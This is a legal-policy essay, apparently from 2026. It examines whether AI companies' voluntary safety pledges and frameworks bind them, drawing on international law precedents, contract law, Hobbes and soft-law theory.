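The 1952 judgment decided only that the concession was not a treaty. vLex's report of the Japanese case *Anglo-Iranian Oil Company v Idemitsu Kosan Kabushiki Kaisha* says the Court held that the concession was an agreement "of a private law nature", but the Court did not decide which law governed the contract. Shafiee's *Technopolitics of a Concessionary Contract* recounts that the company and Iran also disagreed over whether international authorities could arbitrate disputes about the contract's terms. Oil companies had an obvious interest in settling both the governing law and the role of arbitration in advance.

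*Texaco v. Libya* (1977) shows how far they got. Libya nationalised the assets of two American oil companies in 1973 and 1974. The companies' concessions applied Libyan law only where it agreed with international law, and otherwise applied general principles of law. They also provided for arbitration and promised that Libya would not alter the companies' rights without their consent. Libya refused to take part in the arbitration. The sole arbitrator, the French law professor René-Jean Dupuy, held that these terms had "internationalised" the contracts. This gave the companies a limited international capacity to enforce their contractual rights, though it did not make the contracts treaties or the companies anything like states. Dupuy ordered Libya to restore the concessions, and Libya eventually settled by supplying 152 million dollars' worth of crude oil.

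Other lawyers doubt that the parties can place a contract outside every national legal system in this way. Under Kelsen's test, some higher norm has to authorise them to choose international law, and it isn't obvious which norm does. Arbitrators in two parallel cases read the same Libyan clause differently and awarded damages instead of restoration.

Even if Dupuy was right, the AI pledges would not qualify, because they have no clause choosing international law and no provision for arbitration, and in Seoul no state was a contracting party. However, a government could sign a contract with all of these features, for instance one in which an AI developer gives official testers access to unreleased models. Internationalising that contract would protect the state against a company that changed its own policy, whereas in Texaco internationalisation protected companies against a state that changed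 its own law.

### A promise to the whole world

A treaty needs at least two parties, but a state can also bind itself alone. A unilateral promise looks like a better model for the AI commitments, since a company that publishes a safety framework also makes a promise without getting anything in return.

Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to appear. While the case was pending, French officials made a series of public statements. On 8 June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground testing after that summer's series. A note to New Zealand two days later added that the coming atmospheric tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last. The president told a press conference on 25 July that this round would be the last, and the foreign minister told the UN General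 Assembly in September that France had taken steps to test underground from the following year. On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and he agreed, when someone pointed it out, that he had left out the qualification "in the normal course of events".

The day after the foreign minister's speech, Australia's attorney-general told the Australian Senate that in legal terms the country had "nothing from the French Government" to protect it against further tests. But the International Court of Justice (1974), which also considered the October statements, found that France was bound. It held that a state's public declaration creates a legal obligation if the state intends to be bound, even if nobody offers anything in exchange, accepts the declaration or replies to it. France had addressed the world at large and had to assume that other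 states might rely on its words. The Court also found that France had not reserved "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". Since France now had a duty to stop, the Court concluded that there was nothing left to decide.

One objection to the judgment is that France had always maintained that no rule of international law required it to stop, and none of the officials said that their statements were legally binding. The Court inferred an intention to be bound from the words and the circumstances, although it said that judges should interpret such statements restrictively when they limit a state's freedom. A government could reasonably worry about being held to remarks at a press conference. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, later recorded a concern that governments might lose the freedom to make statements without accepting legal commitments.

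Unilateral declarations are not on Article 38's list. Some lawyers say such declarations create obligations but not law, much as a contract does. For Hart, the omission would not be decisive, because law depends on how officials identify it in practice, and the Court has treated such declarations as binding. A consent-based positivist can also accept the result, since France's obligation came from its own will.

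The International Law Commission (2006) turned the case law into ten Guiding Principles. We can test them by imagining the French case with a chief executive in place of the president. Suppose that in July the head of an AI company tells a press conference that this model will be the company's last release before outside testers have finished their work. Other executives repeat this on television and at the United Nations. In October the head of policy repeats it twice more, and agrees that he left out the words "in the normal course of events".

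| Condition | France in 1974 | The AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The promisor is a state | Yes | No |
| The speaker can bind the promisor | Yes. Presidents and foreign ministers can do so by virtue of their office. | Perhaps under company law, but not under this principle |
| The declaration is public | Yes | Yes |
| It shows a will to be bound | Yes, by the Court's inference | As much as France's statements did |
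| Its terms are clear and specific | Yes. No atmospheric tests after the 1974 series. | Yes. No release before outside testing ends. |
| Its form can be oral or written | France used both | The company used both |
| It can address the whole world | Yes | Yes |
| The promisor cannot revoke it arbitrarily | Yes | No such limit in international law |

The company's pledge fails because a company isn't a state, which is also why there is no limit on revoking it. Its wording is no worse than France's. The remaining principles don't help either. One makes a declaration void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, such as the ban on genocide. Another prevents a state from imposing duties on other states without their clear acceptance. The principles allow a state to authorise other people to speak for it in particular areas, so a government could in theory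 authorise a chief executive to make a promise on its behalf, but the obligation would then be the government's.

Real AI commitments are also much vaguer than the one in this example. In 2005 Rwanda's justice minister told a UN body that her country would "shortly" withdraw its remaining reservations to human rights treaties. The Court held in 2006 that this statement was too general to bind Rwanda, partly because it gave no definite time. A company's statement that it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting is similarly vague. The Seoul text also describes its commitments as voluntary and allows for approaches to change, and the Commission treats any terms about revocation as relevant to whether a state may withdraw its promise. So even if a government had issued the Seoul text as a declaration about its own laboratories, the text would probably have created little legal duty.

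Trump's signature on the Joint Commitment doesn't change this. A US president can bind the United States by a declaration, but the document's promises concern what the companies will do. It contains no clear undertaking by the United States to other countries.

### Spoken undertakings

If the French president could bind his country at a press conference, a pledge does not necessarily need formal documents to be binding. An older case involved an even less formal exchange.

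In July 1919 Denmark wanted other countries to recognise its sovereignty over all of Greenland. Its diplomat in Norway raised the subject with the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, and mentioned that Denmark would not oppose Norway's wishes over Spitsbergen, an Arctic archipelago. Eight days later Ihlen replied that the Norwegian government "would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question". In 1921 Norway refused to confirm this in writing, and in 1931 it proclaimed that it was occupying part of eastern Greenland.

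The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Norway in 1933 by twelve votes to two. According to the judgment on WorldCourts, the Court found it "beyond all dispute" that Ihlen's reply bound Norway, because he had given it as foreign minister, on behalf of his government, to another country's diplomat, on a matter within his responsibilities. The reply obliged Norway not to contest Danish sovereignty over Greenland, and therefore not to occupy any part of it. The Court did not read the reply as an immediate recognition of that sovereignty, because Ihlen had spoken about the future.

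Lawyers still argue about whether this was a unilateral promise. The Court thought Denmark's position on Spitsbergen and Norway's on Greenland might well have depended on each other, which would make the exchange look more like a bargain. Anzilotti, who dissented, thought the Court should first have decided whether the two governments had made a valid agreement. Either way, the obligation did not depend on a signed document.

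However, Ihlen had recorded the Danish request and his reply in a written minute. Norway produced the minute in court, and Denmark did not dispute its text. The judges could therefore argue about the meaning of particular words, including the tense of a verb.

The understanding between the United States and China on military AI is much harder to examine. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it on CNBC on 20 November 2026, after Trump had met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI systems make. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this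 agreement. In China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a broader idea that does not mention military decisions.

Both presidents had the capacity to bind their countries, and the Ihlen case suggests that they could have done so in conversation, but nobody outside the room knows what they said. A Treasury secretary's summary on television is only evidence of an agreement. The summary is also unclear on the main point, because a human is "involved" whether an officer approves every strike or switches on a system in the morning and lets it choose targets all day. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

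The understanding therefore does badly on one of the five questions that apply to any commitment, which is whether people can ascertain its content. There is also little sign that either president intended a legal obligation. An unpublished record could change this assessment, as Ihlen's minute would have done if it had stayed unpublished in Norway's files until 1931. For now, the companies' pledges at Seoul are considerably clearer than what the two presidents are supposed to have agreed, although only the presidents, as heads of state, could have made international law.

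### Custom and general principles

Custom seems to be the source most open to gradual change. A rule of customary international law exists if states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. This acceptance separates law from habit. Heads of state usually greet visiting leaders with a guard of honour, but no government thinks that international law requires one.

Frontier AI companies could not create a rule of customary international law by testing their models for biological risks, even if all of them did so for the next ten years and came to regard it as an obligation. In its 2018 conclusions on identifying customary international law, the International Law Commission said that the practice that counts is primarily that of states, and in some cases that of international organisations. The conduct of other actors, which the Commission's commentary says include transnational corporations,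 does not contribute to forming a customary rule, though it may be relevant when assessing what states do.

Companies can still influence international law indirectly, because states may copy them. If states do, a new rule could form quickly, as it did for the continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends from a coast. In September 1945 President Truman proclaimed that the United States controlled the natural resources of its shelf. Mexico and other countries soon made similar claims, and by 1958 a treaty included the main idea. The Commission says the proclamation started a customary process that produced a new rule "in a very short time".

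But Truman was making a claim about the rights of a state, and other states responded with claims of their own. If several countries required AI developers to publish safety frameworks, their laws would be state practice. Those laws would support a customary rule only if the countries also believed that international law obliged them to pass them. Most governments that regulate AI seem to think they are making a policy choice, and they would not accuse a country without such a law of breaching international law.

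General principles of law offer even less support for treating a company's pledge as binding. *A Functional Approach to “General Principles of International Law”* describes them as a source that courts have long applied in disputes between states. The obvious candidate is good faith, on which the Court relied in *Nuclear Tests*. In a 1988 dispute between Nicaragua and Honduras, however, the Court said that good faith is not a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist. It affects how a party must carry out a duty it already has, so it cannot by itself oblige a company to keep a public promise.

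### What governments promised at Bletchley and Seoul

States can make international law and companies can't, so it matters what states undertook at the summits where the companies made their pledges.

The first AI safety summit was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. They resolved to work together to identify those risks and develop policies for them, while recognising that national approaches might differ. They also affirmed that the developers of the most powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but no government promised to stop a dangerous model or pass a law.

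According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union went a little further at Seoul, agreeing to develop shared thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. Examples included significant help with making chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. They set an "ambition" of having proposals ready to discuss before the next summit, in France. China took part in the discussions but is not listed as a signatory, although one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, had joined the corporate pledge the day before.

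Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, explained the difference between the two texts. Companies would set thresholds of risk beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The governments had promised only to work together, so the more demanding commitments came from the companies, which could not make international law.

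A government text can be binding even if it is titled a "declaration". In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting between Qatar's and Bahrain's foreign ministers were an international agreement, although Bahrain's minister insisted that he had never meant to conclude one. The minutes recorded commitments that the two governments had accepted, including how to take their territorial dispute to the Court. The Bletchley and Seoul texts contain few such commitments. A government that "resolves to work together" has hardly accepted a duty that a judge could apply, because it would be hard to tell when the government had broken it.

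*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that many international efforts on AI rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. It proposes a treaty under which developers could train models using more than a certain amount of computing power only with rigorous oversight. Developers would have to undergo audits of their models, security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order them to pause. Such a treaty would at least address the same subjects as the companies' promises.

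### The Council of Europe convention

States have already negotiated a treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and was the first international AI treaty meant to be legally binding. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Countries outside Europe can also join the convention. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025.

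A state that signs the convention must also ratify it to become a party. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. By mid-2025 more than a dozen states had signed, but the convention did not yet have the required ratifications. A state that has signed but not ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat the convention's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry out the provisions. Even a state that becomes a party may later withdraw.

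The convention easily passes the test for a treaty, because states concluded it in writing and meant international law to govern it. Its rules for private developers are much looser than its form suggests. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must "address" the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It declares whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". Any duties for OpenAI or Mistral AI would come from the domestic law that a party adopted to carry out the convention, not from the convention itself.

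The convention also requires parties to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but not to impose one. It exempts national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model might therefore get no guidance from the convention on whether to continue, while the Seoul pledge addresses that decision directly.

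## What the texts say and who can change them

The Seoul signatories' wording determines how firmly they committed themselves on that decision. A lawyer would ask whether the companies meant to take on a legal duty, and whether the wording is certain enough for anyone to tell when they have broken it. Companies rarely state their legal intentions outright, so a court would have to infer them.

### How courts infer an intention to be bound

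In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and discussed which country had rights to the continental shelf under the Aegean Sea. Afterwards they gave the press a joint communiqué, which neither had signed or initialled, recording their decision that the International Court of Justice should resolve the dispute. Greece took Turkey to the Court the next year and argued that Turkey had agreed in Brussels to let the Court decide.

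The Court held in 1978 that a press communiqué can be a binding agreement. Whether one is depends above all on "its actual terms" and on the circumstances in which the governments drew it up. Before and after the Brussels meeting, Turkey had talked about going to the Court jointly, once the two countries had negotiated what to ask it. The judges concluded that the prime ministers had not committed immediately and unconditionally to letting either country sue alone.

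The Court took the same approach in 1994, when it found that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were binding. It saw no need to consider what Bahrain's minister had privately intended, because the text he signed recorded commitments. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who signed a pledge only for publicity could not escape it on that ground if it was worded as an obligation.

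English courts treat contracts in much the same way. They presume that businesses mean their agreements to be legally binding unless the parties say otherwise. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), three paper firms had written that their arrangement was not "a formal or legal agreement" and that they "honourably" pledged themselves to it. The House of Lords held that the arrangement itself created no legal duties. President Trump's phrase "morally binding" has nearly the same effect for the Joint Commitment. He used it when speaking to reporters and it does not appear in the text, but a court would count it among the circumstances, along with his praise that day for the companies' "tremendous self-policing", which Duball reported.

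### The wording of the collective pledges

The Seoul signatories "undertake" to develop their models responsibly and "commit" not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. Treaty drafters use the same verbs, but the companies also called these commitments voluntary and put an escape clause near the top. Under that clause, in AGORA's copy, the signatories' approaches to achieving three broad outcomes, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", "may evolve in the future".

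The promise not to deploy is in paragraph IV, so read literally, it is one of the approaches that a company may change as long as it explains its reasons in public. Only the outcome, that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", is fixed. A critic of a company that dropped the promise could reply that the drafters had testing methods in mind when they allowed changes. Most people in Seoul probably understood the clause that way, but a court that looked at the actual terms would find it hard to ignore the paragraph numbers.

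The American companies that made commitments to the Biden administration were more specific about how long their promises would last. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended them to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This sets a definite end point, although such regulations may never come. It also suggests that the companies saw regulation as different from what they were agreeing to.

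The Joint Commitment, as reproduced in Free Press Journal, opens with the statement that the signatories "believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It then lists four layers of controls, each introduced by a verb such as "implement", "empower" or "partner". In the news report, companies "must" do these things, but that word is the reporter's. It is easy to check whether a company has an outside auditor, but whether its internal controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion.

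### Promises, aims and recommendations in the company frameworks

Anthropic is the most explicit about the status of its own text. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which replaced version 3.3 on 8 July, describes itself as a "voluntary framework" and a "living document". Much of it nevertheless consists of unqualified promises. Anthropic promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to pay an outsider about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

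Anthropic promises less in other parts of the text. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving its protections, which it says are "not hard commitments". It will "strive to avoid" making goals easier simply because it is failing to reach them. It also recommends precautions for the whole industry but says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic lists its own plans beside its recommendations to the industry in one table. It recommends that developers of models that could automate AI research protect them from theft, even by state-backed teams. It thinks this would take roughly the level of security that the research institute RAND designed to stop routine attacks by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic's own corresponding plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security. It deserves some credit for publishing the gap between what it thinks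 safety requires and what it promises, but nobody could hold it to the recommendation.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made parts of their frameworks depend on what other companies do. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the danger. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind described certain protections as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

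The table sorts some of these statements by how much the company has promised. "Unconditional" here means only that the promise does not depend on what competitors do.

| Kind of statement | Text | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional promise | Seoul pledge | Not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds |
| Unconditional promise | Joint Commitment | Partner with an independent outside auditor or evaluator |
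| Unconditional promise | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Publish a risk report every three to six months |
| Promise that depends on competitors | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Delay a highly capable model if no competitor will soon have one |
| Promise that depends on competitors | OpenAI, April 2025 | Keep its safeguards, unless a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Aim | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Reach the goals in its roadmap |
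| Recommendation | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Argue for security against state-backed theft across the industry |
| Recommendation | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Apply certain protections, perhaps only if others do |

The unconditional promises in the company frameworks are mostly about procedure. Anthropic also makes a substantive one, to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For more capable models, it mainly promises to report, to have outsiders review some of the reports, and to take certain precautions if competitors behave in certain ways.

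### What the competitor clauses leave out

Most of Anthropic's competitor clauses concern what it calls highly capable models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is under control. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay its own model until it can do so. If a competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort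 to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these clauses requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind. In cases the clauses do not cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It left this gap deliberately, arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. That may be good policy, but it means Anthropic has not promised to wait when waiting would set it back the most.

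A conditional promise can be as binding as an unconditional one. An insurer that promises to pay if your house burns down has to pay when it does, and the insurer does not have the final say on whether there was a fire. Anthropic, by contrast, decides for itself whether its evidence about competitors is "clear" or "strong", and admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether a clause applies.

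### How one study scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The four groups of criteria, which had equal weight, covered identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. Each company received between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, with a firm promise earning more than a phrase like "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores.

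| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Nvidia | 16% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most of the companies could have improved a great deal by adopting each other's practices.

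These scores do not measure how binding the frameworks are, so a company that firmly promised to do very little could score badly. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, because it draws on practices that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies had written, not what they did or whether their methods were any good, and they acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree about particular scores. SaferAI had also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, not the rewritten version now in force.

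The findings on wording are more useful for judging certainty. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also kept their discretion over major decisions, such as pausing development, and left unclear who had the final say. Google DeepMind scored slightly below Meta, partly because it relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Another ranking, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent because it counted more than the frameworks. The researchers concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. That is a serious weakness by Raz's test, since such promises settle little in advance.

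### Who can change Anthropic's policy

Even a clear promise may be worth little if the company can rewrite it. Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them that year. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors. Anthropic must log the changes and publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it does not have to give advance notice.

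The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who can propose changes to the policy, also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and approves decisions to develop or release models. Staff can report suspected breaches to someone other than the officer, and a board member must be able to receive any report about the officer's own conduct. The board and the trust must both approve a risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on risks that other companies are creating anyway. According to Anthropic's update log (2026), version 3.2 allowed the trust, from April 2026, to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The trust still cannot veto amendments to the policy.

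A small change to a definition can matter as much as a new rule. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), one way to cross the threshold for automated research was for AI progress to reach double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. By version 3.4, progress also had to be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had observed without such help.

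Suppose progress on some index never ran faster than 6 points a year before AI began to contribute, would by now have slowed to 4 points without AI, and is actually running at 9. Under version 3.1 the threshold would be 8 points, so Anthropic would have crossed it. Under version 3.4 it would be 12, so Anthropic would not have crossed it. Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the start of runaway acceleration, and that progress may never accelerate if AI only keeps it from slowing down. This argument is reasonable, but crossing the threshold brings duties, including an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model, and Anthropic itself changed the threshold that would trigger its duties.

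### Can anyone be bound by a rule they can repeal?

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for doubting that anyone can bind himself. He argued that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws because he can repeal any law he finds troublesome. The sovereign can therefore be free of the law whenever he wants, and anyone who can be free whenever he wants is free already. Hobbes concluded that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". Austin similarly claimed that a man who sets a law for himself has only formed an intention.

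Applied to Anthropic, the argument is that the company made its policy and can revoke it, so it was never bound by the policy. If this is sound, it makes no difference how firmly the promises are worded. But the same reasoning would also seem to show that no legislature is ever bound by its own statutes, which is a reason to doubt the argument.

Hobbes's argument is weak where it moves from "free whenever he wants to be" to "free already". The British Parliament could abolish speed limits next week, but a minister who speeds before the vote still breaks the law. Parliament can repeal the limits only by a set procedure, and no member can do it alone. Hobbes was thinking of a sovereign who could change the law by willing it. Anthropic's chief executive is more like the minister. He can propose an amendment but cannot approve it, so if he released a model in breach of the policy before the board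 had acted, he would break a rule he had no power to waive.

Under this reply, individuals cannot set the rule aside, but the institution as a whole can still release itself. In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales tried to bind later parliaments by passing a law that required a referendum to abolish the state's upper house, and also to repeal the requirement itself. After an election, the new parliament tried to do both without a referendum. The courts stopped it, and the Privy Council in London upheld their decision in 1932. The case is consistent with Hobbes, because the New South Wales parliament was bound by a law that a different parliament had made. The judges relied on a British statute of 1865, which required colonial legislatures to follow whatever procedure the law in force laid down.

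Without such an outside authority, an institution that interprets its own rules may be able to change their effect without amending them, as the US Senate did in November 2013. The Senate's written rules required sixty votes to end debate on a nomination and even more to end debate on a rule change. The presiding officer applied the sixty-vote rule, and a majority of 52 senators voted to overturn the ruling. From then on a bare majority could end debate on most nominations, although the text of the rule had not changed. Anthropic's amendment procedure has the same limitation, because the Responsible Scaling Officer could read "strong argument" generously without a board vote or an entry in the change log.

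In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a board generally cannot change the company's charter without a shareholder vote. The directors have to follow the charter, and a shareholder can ask a court to hold them to it. If Anthropic moved one of its safety promises into its charter, its managers and directors could no longer release themselves from it. The shareholders could still vote to release the company, and might be keen to if the promise was delaying a profitable model.

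Under a contract, the person who is owed something holds the power of release. If I owe you a hundred pounds, you can cancel the debt but I can't. Hobbes's argument doesn't apply to an ordinary contract, because the debtor is not bound "to himself only". It does apply when a contract lets one party change the terms at will. American courts call such a promise illusory and may refuse to enforce it. In 2009 a federal court in Texas refused to hold Blockbuster's customers to an arbitration clause because the video-rental chain had reserved the right to change its terms at any time. But in 2002 the Texas Supreme Court had upheld an arbitration scheme that the oil-services company Halliburton could amend, because Halliburton had to give its employees ten days' notice and could not apply a change to disputes it already knew about.

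A power to amend does not always make a promise meaningless. The test seems to be whether the promisor can use that power to escape a duty that has already fallen due. Anthropic can adopt a new policy on the day it publishes it, and the amendment clause does not stop it from doing so just as a model crosses a threshold. A ninety-day notice period would answer much of Hobbes's objection, provided the company could not amend that period as quickly as the rest of the policy.

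For now, Hobbes is mostly right about Anthropic as a company but mostly wrong about the people inside it, because any employee, including the chief executive, is subject to rules that somebody else controls. The company addressed its policy to the public, but the public has no say in whether the company is released from it. By contrast, the International Court of Justice decided that France had not kept an arbitrary power to reconsider its statements on nuclear testing.

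### Executive Order 14409

Valid law does not always bind companies, although it does in the cases so far. President Trump's June 2026 order, "Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", told a group of officials led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for examining frontier models before release. Companies may, but need not, give the government access to an unreleased model up to thirty days before they offer it to trusted partners. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) quotes the order as disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

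Like the September order on vocabulary, this one is a valid legal act by the tests of Kelsen and Hart, but it does not bind everyone it concerns. The officials who received the instruction had a legal duty to produce a framework, while the companies have no legal duty to take part in it. As De Mooy explains, an executive order cannot create new obligations for private firms unless it uses powers that Congress has already granted, and this one contains no such obligations. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, calls it a textbook example of soft law, which is accurate for the companies but not for the National Security Agency.

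The framework itself is harder to classify. It was due in early August, and Nolan reported that the government kept it private. The Seoul pledge, which has no legal force, is public. Nobody outside the process could find out which abilities bring a model under the framework's review, when the thirty days begin, or what happens if they run out. Companies that have seen the framework may know what the government expects of them, so it may still guide them, but customers, smaller developers and members of Congress cannot tell whether anyone is following it.

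Austin might have refused to call the scheme voluntary, since for him a request backed by a threat is a command. The government can harm companies that refuse. While officials were designing the framework, it used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. De Mooy thinks the companies probably cooperate because resisting would harm them more than cooperating. She does not document a threat against any company that declined, though, and the shutdown may have had other causes. If officials did make such threats, Austin would call the request a command, but Kelsen and Hart would call it only pressure, because no law authorises the government to punish a company for staying out.

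The scheme could become more demanding without a statute. Liu describes how this happened in cybersecurity. In 2013 President Obama ordered a federal standards agency to write a voluntary framework for protecting computer systems. In 2017 another order made the framework compulsory for federal agencies, which had ninety days to report on how they were implementing it and risked trouble with their budgets if they did badly. The framework remained voluntary for most private companies.

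The executive order could also be revoked. Liu points out that executive orders are "easily canceled with a signature", and Trump had already rescinded the previous administration's orders on AI oversight. He needs nobody's approval to revoke this one, whereas Anthropic's chief executive needs a board vote to change the company's voluntary policy.

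## Whether a pledge can bind without being law

Trump could revoke that order this afternoon, but it is law for as long as it stands. Anthropic's policy isn't law, however many people have to approve a change to it. Some lawyers would conclude that the policy binds nobody, and that the Seoul pledge doesn't either. Their argument runs:

1. Every rule is either law or not law.
2. The AI companies' pledges are not law.
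3. Only law binds.
4. Therefore, the pledges do not bind the companies.

The second and third premises would be enough to support the conclusion. The first rules out the obvious objection that the pledges are a weak kind of law and so bind the companies weakly.

The second premise is largely right, since the pledges are not treaties, custom or, apparently, contracts. A new contract or statute could change the companies' legal position, but a sceptic can accept that without giving up the argument. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on the other two premises.

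### Can a rule be partly law?

By the early 1980s international lawyers were using "soft law" for both legal rules too vague to compel anyone in practice and precise provisions in texts with no legal force. Weil (1983), in *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?*, thought this caused confusion. He would have kept the term for the vague legal rules, because he considered provisions in non-legal texts "simply not law at all". Gamble describes Weil's idea as a threshold, so that a norm becomes law at a particular point instead of hardening gradually.

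D'Aspremont drew a similar distinction in a 2008 article and defended it in *Softness in International Law* (2009), which argues that a legal instrument can have soft content but no instrument can be partly legal: "An act is a legal act or is not a legal act." The Council of Europe's AI convention has soft content where it tells states to "address" the risks of private AI. The Joint Commitment's clause on an outside auditor has fairly definite content but isn't legal in form. D'Aspremont observes that both kinds of softness leave people legally free to do as they like. Strengthening the convention would mean rewriting its wording, while the auditor clause could keep its wording but would need a legal form.

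The Dutch lawyer Jan Klabbers went further in "The Redundancy of Soft Law" (1996), arguing that the category is unnecessary because ordinary law already allows for nuance. A legal rule can be broad or narrow, and a breach can be trivial or grave, but Klabbers denied that one legal rule, such as the rule against murder, can be more binding than another, such as a parking rule.

Richard Baxter, an American judge on the International Court of Justice, had taken the other side in *International Law in Her Infinite Variety* (1980), calling it "excessively simplistic" to divide written norms into those that bind and those that don't. One of his examples is a 1976 treaty provision that requires members of the International Monetary Fund to "endeavour" to direct their policies towards orderly growth, "with due regard to" their circumstances. The provision is binding, but it would be very hard to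 show that a government had broken it.

Baxter contrasted such provisions with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of understandings on security and human rights between Western and communist states. Parts of it are much more exact than the monetary treaty, such as the undertaking to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. But its last pages declare it ineligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty. According to a footnote in Schachter (1977), *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, even this wording had to be negotiated, because the Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania had objected to an explicit statement that the Act was not a treaty. Baxter concluded that the differences between written norms are "not qualitative but quantitative".

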